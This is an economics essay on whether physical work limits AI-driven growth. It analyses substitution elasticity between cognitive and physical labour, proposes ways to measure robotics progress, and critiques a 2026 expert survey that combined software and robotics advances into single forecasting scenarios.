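People can also avoid a physical bottleneck by buying different things. If AI made online lessons, design and entertainment nearly free, households might choose more of them and fewer trips, meals out and physical goods. The economy would then behave as if σ were higher. In the example, raising σ from 0.5 to 1 increases the gain from 2.0 times to 3.5 times. This substitution usually takes time, so σ may be higher over twenty years than over two.

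The history of computers is a reason for caution, since their share of income fell as they became cheaper. If σ is below one for cognitive work as well, spending will shift towards the physical work that has become scarce. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, in which activities whose productivity grows slowly take up a rising share of spending. Conversable Economist similarly argues that AI could provide endless entertainment on a screen but can't create more land, and that people will still need somewhere to live and something to eat.

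### Measuring σ and the pace of robotics

The shift in spending offers a way to measure σ. If companies and households choose the cheapest combination of the two kinds of work, the ratio of their spending on cognitive work to their spending on physical work is proportional to

(price of cognitive work / price of physical work)^(1 − σ)

If AI halves the price of cognitive work relative to physical work, the ratio of cognitive to physical spending falls by 29% at σ = 0.5, stays the same at σ = 1 and doubles at σ = 2. Economists could estimate σ by tracking total spending on each kind of work and the prices of fixed assignments, such as reviewing a standard contract and rewiring a standard kitchen. They would need estimates for whole economies as well as for companies, because even if a builder is unable to replace bricklaying with software, customers may be able to buy less building.

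It is hard to separate a change in price from a change in who does the work. If robots take over some physical tasks during the same years, physical work becomes cheaper too, and the estimate of σ will be wrong unless the price figures include the robots. Comparing industries that adopted office AI early with similar ones that adopted it late would help, especially if neither group used many robots. Wages would be another check, since a physical bottleneck should raise the pay of electricians relative to office workers who earn about the same today.

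The most useful measurement for robotics would be an annual test of real robots on the same random sample of physical tasks, in places new to them. It should record the success rate, the time taken and the full cost, including human supervision and repairs. Robots that succeed but cost more than a worker won't raise x. Researchers could also measure x for physical tasks directly by asking businesses which tasks they had automated during the year, and use the answers instead of ChatGPT's estimates.

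Bara calls for estimates of how much more computing physical work takes than cognitive work. Robot developers could supply these by publishing the computing used per completed task, alongside the cost of the hardware. The estimates need regular updating, because costs can fall as quickly as they did in Leet and colleagues' robot-arm tests.

AI guidance is easier to test because it needs no new machines. Researchers could randomly assign novice technicians to do the same repairs with or without an AI guide, and compare their speed and mistakes with those of experienced technicians. Repeating the trial with each new generation of models would show how quickly AI is increasing the amount of physical work people can do.

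## The 2026 survey that joined cognitive and physical progress in one scenario

Anyone who uses a growth model has to assume how fast machines will improve at physical work. Researchers can instead ask people what they expect. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists and others to forecast the US economy under three scenarios for AI in 2030. Each scenario pairs a level of progress in research and software with a similar level in robotics. The survey therefore has no forecast for a world in which software improves much faster than robots.

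The respondents were 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. They answered between October 2025 and February 2026 and took eight hours on average. About 3% of the invited experts completed the survey. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers reweighted their answers by experience and region. For most results, the researchers combine the company and policy groups as "AI experts".

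### Robots and software in each scenario

The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people by the end of 2030, whether or not companies have adopted it. They cover research, problem-solving, creativity, agency (carrying out projects independently) and robotics.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Reviews literature as well as a capable PhD student | Makes rapid advances in areas such as solar cells, with human assistants | Finishes years of research in days, weeks or months |
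| Freelance software jobs | Does half of those that take a person a day | Does almost all that take up to five days | Matches or beats every human freelancer |
| Household robots | Make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do these jobs in any US home, as fast and reliably as most people | Do the dishes and fix plumbing problems in any home in the world, faster than most people |
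| Factory robots | Do specific, repetitive tasks | Adapt to new tasks without extensive reprogramming | Do the full range of tasks, including the most dexterous |
| Self-driving cars | Can't yet drive everywhere | Go anywhere a human driver can | Also drive off-road, and are 99.9% safer than human drivers |

AI in late 2026 already fits more than one scenario. The best models can finish software tasks that take a person about a working week, the task length in the moderate scenario, but probably less reliably than that scenario requires. Household robots have not clearly reached even the slow scenario. In February, Epoch AI put kitchen cleaning at the second-lowest of its five stages.

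Respondents estimated the probability that a panel of experts in 2030 would choose each scenario as the best overall match. Economists gave 38.6% to slow progress, 47.4% to moderate and 14.0% to rapid, or 61.4% to moderate and rapid combined. The other groups gave similar combined totals, from 55% among superforecasters to 62% among AI experts.

The question may have influenced these answers. Respondents read that an earlier panel had given the moderate scenario 47.9% on average, very close to the economists' figure. They also had no option below the "slow" scenario, which already includes robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes.

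### Growth with and without rapid progress

Respondents forecast average annual GDP growth for two five-year periods, one ending at the start of 2030 and the other at the start of 2050. They first gave an unconditional forecast, reflecting everything they expected to happen, and then one for each scenario. The table gives each group's median.

| Group | 2030, unconditional | 2030, rapid | 2050, unconditional | 2050, rapid |
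|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

US growth averaged 2.4% a year from 2021 to 2025, and the unconditional forecasts look similar. Most official and private forecasts are lower, closer to 2%. If the economists' forecast for the rapid scenario came true, the economy in 2050 would be about 25% larger than in their unconditional forecast.

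The 2030 figures are a poor guide to what respondents think capable AI would do. The growth period ends at the start of 2030, while the scenarios describe AI at the end of that year, so much of the progress could come too late to count. The 2050 figures leave two decades for adoption but are much less certain. In the rapid scenario, economists' median forecast was 1.0% growth at the 10th percentile and 7.0% at the 90th.

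Economists expected capable robots to affect physical jobs. Karger and colleagues asked about the share of the labour force in construction, manufacturing, mining and similar industries, which was about 13% in 2025. The median forecast for 2050 was 11% unconditionally and 8% in the rapid scenario, a reduction of more than a quarter. Rapid progress lowered the forecast for white-collar industries by only about a tenth, from 22% to 20%. The survey grouped workers by industry rather than by task, so a construction company's accountant counts as blue-collar and a lorry driver counts as a service worker.

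### What the economists disagree about

Cunningham compared growth forecasts and concluded that people disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve, not about its economic effects. Karger and colleagues split the variance of the forecasts, a measure of their spread, into components and reached the opposite conclusion.

They fitted a probability distribution to each respondent's low, middle and high forecasts, and pooled the distributions. Some of the variance in the pool arises within scenarios, because growth could take many values even if everyone knew how capable AI would be. The rest arises between scenarios, because expected growth depends on which one happens. Each part then divides into individual respondents' uncertainty and differences between respondents. For economists' growth forecasts, the shares were:

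| Source of variance | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the variance therefore comes from individual economists being very unsure of their own forecasts, not from disagreement between them. Nearly all of the disagreement is about how AI of a given capability would affect growth.

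The middle half of economists put the chance of rapid progress between 6.7% and 20%. Rapid progress raised the median 2030 growth forecast by only 0.8 percentage points, so moving from the bottom of that range to the top changes expected growth by about 0.1 points. The middle half of growth forecasts within the rapid scenario ran from 2.9% to 4.5%, a much larger difference of 1.6 points.

Other evidence suggests that people can agree about AI and disagree about the economy. A separate expert panel in February 2026 thought rapid progress was more likely than this survey's respondents did, but made similar economic forecasts. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening. They still consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and think 4–5% is a more reasonable baseline.

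The decomposition wrongly counts disagreement over whether progress will be slow or moderate as disagreement about economics, because it treats the two as one scenario. Economists disagreed most about the slow scenario, with the middle half giving it probabilities from 16.8% to 60%. The effect is probably modest, since median growth forecasts for the two scenarios in 2030 differ by only 0.6 points.

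### The scenario nobody forecast

A more serious problem is that each scenario combines software and robots. Karger and colleagues told respondents that progress might be uneven and asked them to choose the scenario that fitted best on balance. Four of the five areas are mainly cognitive. If AI in 2030 matched the rapid scenario in those four and the slow one in robotics, many experts would probably still call it rapid. But the growth forecasts for the rapid scenario would not fit, because robots in that world could load some dishwashers and do repetitive factory tasks but little else. The moderate forecasts would not fit either, since even the moderate scenario has robots that can work in any American home.

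For the same reason, 61.4% is not the economists' probability that such robots will exist by 2030. Some respondents may have expected only the software to reach that level.

Joined scenarios can also make a disagreement about robots look like one about economics. Suppose half the respondents accept the rapid scenario as written and forecast 5% growth, while the other half assume robots will lag and forecast 3%. They might all agree on how each kind of AI would affect growth, but the decomposition would still count the two-point gap as disagreement about economic effects.

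Karger and colleagues acknowledge this problem and think its effect was small. Respondents whose written reasons departed from the scenarios mostly assumed faster cognitive progress and slower robotics. This is only partly reassuring, because if everyone had made that assumption, it would have added no disagreement, but their forecasts would be for a different scenario from the one in the survey. If only some did, they were forecasting for less capable robots than the other respondents were.

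There are good reasons to combine cognitive and physical progress in one scenario. Language models' recent success at controlling robot arms suggests that progress in one may bring progress in the other. Separate scenarios would also have lengthened a survey that already took eight hours. And a lag in robotics in 2030 may matter less for the 2050 forecasts, because robots would have 20 years to catch up.

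### Did physical limits make economists cautious?

The economists' written reasons show that physical limits affected their forecasts. Many respondents expected AI to spread slowly at first, especially in robotics. One economist predicted little change in growth by 2030 because "Power plants and robots need to be built first." *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which helped run the survey, also mentions the years needed to build data centres and robot factories.

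But physical limits were probably not the main reason for the modest growth forecasts. The most common explanation was that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly. Economists pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. This argument applies to office software as much as to robots. Others mentioned trade wars, an ageing population and falling immigration, which would hold back growth whatever robots could do. The role of physical limits is hard to isolate, because "slow diffusion" could mean a bank that delays using a chatbot or a robot that nobody has built yet.

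A different set of scenarios also suggests that robots are not the only reason for the low forecasts. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the automation of cognitive work. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP growth reaches 15% a year, far above the 3.3% that economists forecast for a scenario with highly capable robots. Much of the difference probably comes from adoption, since the extreme scenario specifies how much work AI does, while the survey specifies only what AI could do.

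Two of the survey's questions might have helped. One asked respondents to divide 100 points among the five areas according to how much progress in each alone would affect the economy. The other asked for the probability that, by the end of 2030, people could buy a single household robot that does at least four of five chores as well as the median person, with over 99% reliability. The chores were handling the dishwasher, laundry, unloading groceries, basic cooking and vacuuming. The paper's appendix on AI progress doesn't give results for either question.

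### Asking about software and robots separately

A survey could instead combine slow or rapid cognitive progress with slow or rapid robotics, giving four scenarios. An economist might forecast 2.0% growth if both are slow, 2.8% if only cognitive progress is rapid, 2.4% if only robotics is rapid and 4.5% if both are. Rapid robotics would add 0.4 percentage points when cognitive progress is slow and 1.7 when it is rapid, which would suggest that this economist sees physical work as a weak link. An economist who expected rapid robotics to add 0.4 points in both cases would have some other reason for caution.

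Respondents could also give each combination a probability. Someone who thought fast progress in software with slow progress in robots was very unlikely would apparently expect the two to advance together. To save time, researchers could ask each respondent about only two of the four combinations, chosen at random.

Forecasting researchers have already asked narrower questions. METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters, which focused on automating AI research. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey from April and May 2026 that defined artificial general intelligence by non-physical work alone. The median expert gave it an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it did, expected it by 2050.

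Expert forecasts can differ by decades depending on the question asked. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a large expert survey in which the median forecast was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Full automation also requires businesses to adopt the technology, so physical work can't explain the whole 69-year gap.

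### Forecasts that proved too cautious

Respondents may have underestimated software progress in particular. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts were more optimistic than most, but still far too low on two benchmarks.

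| Outcome | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
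| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Solving a famous open maths problem, such as a Millennium problem | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

None of these outcomes measures AI's ability to do physical work. Two measure use and sales, and the rest are digital tests or mathematics. Forecasting questions are prone to the same coverage bias as benchmarks, because they need an outcome that someone will measure by a known date. The review is therefore strong evidence that people underestimated digital progress, but it gives little reason to raise forecasts for robots by the same amount.

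Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. This fits the economists' caution, although 18 months is too short to test a forecast for 2050.

Forecasts of progress in robotics could be too low, as the roboticist Benjie Holson's was, or too high, as the slow spread of self-driving cars suggests. If forecasters have underestimated progress in software more than in robotics, rapid cognitive progress with slow robotics is more likely than the survey's respondents would have thought. The Forecasting Research Institute has since surveyed its expert panel about robotics separately, so researchers can eventually score those forecasts too.
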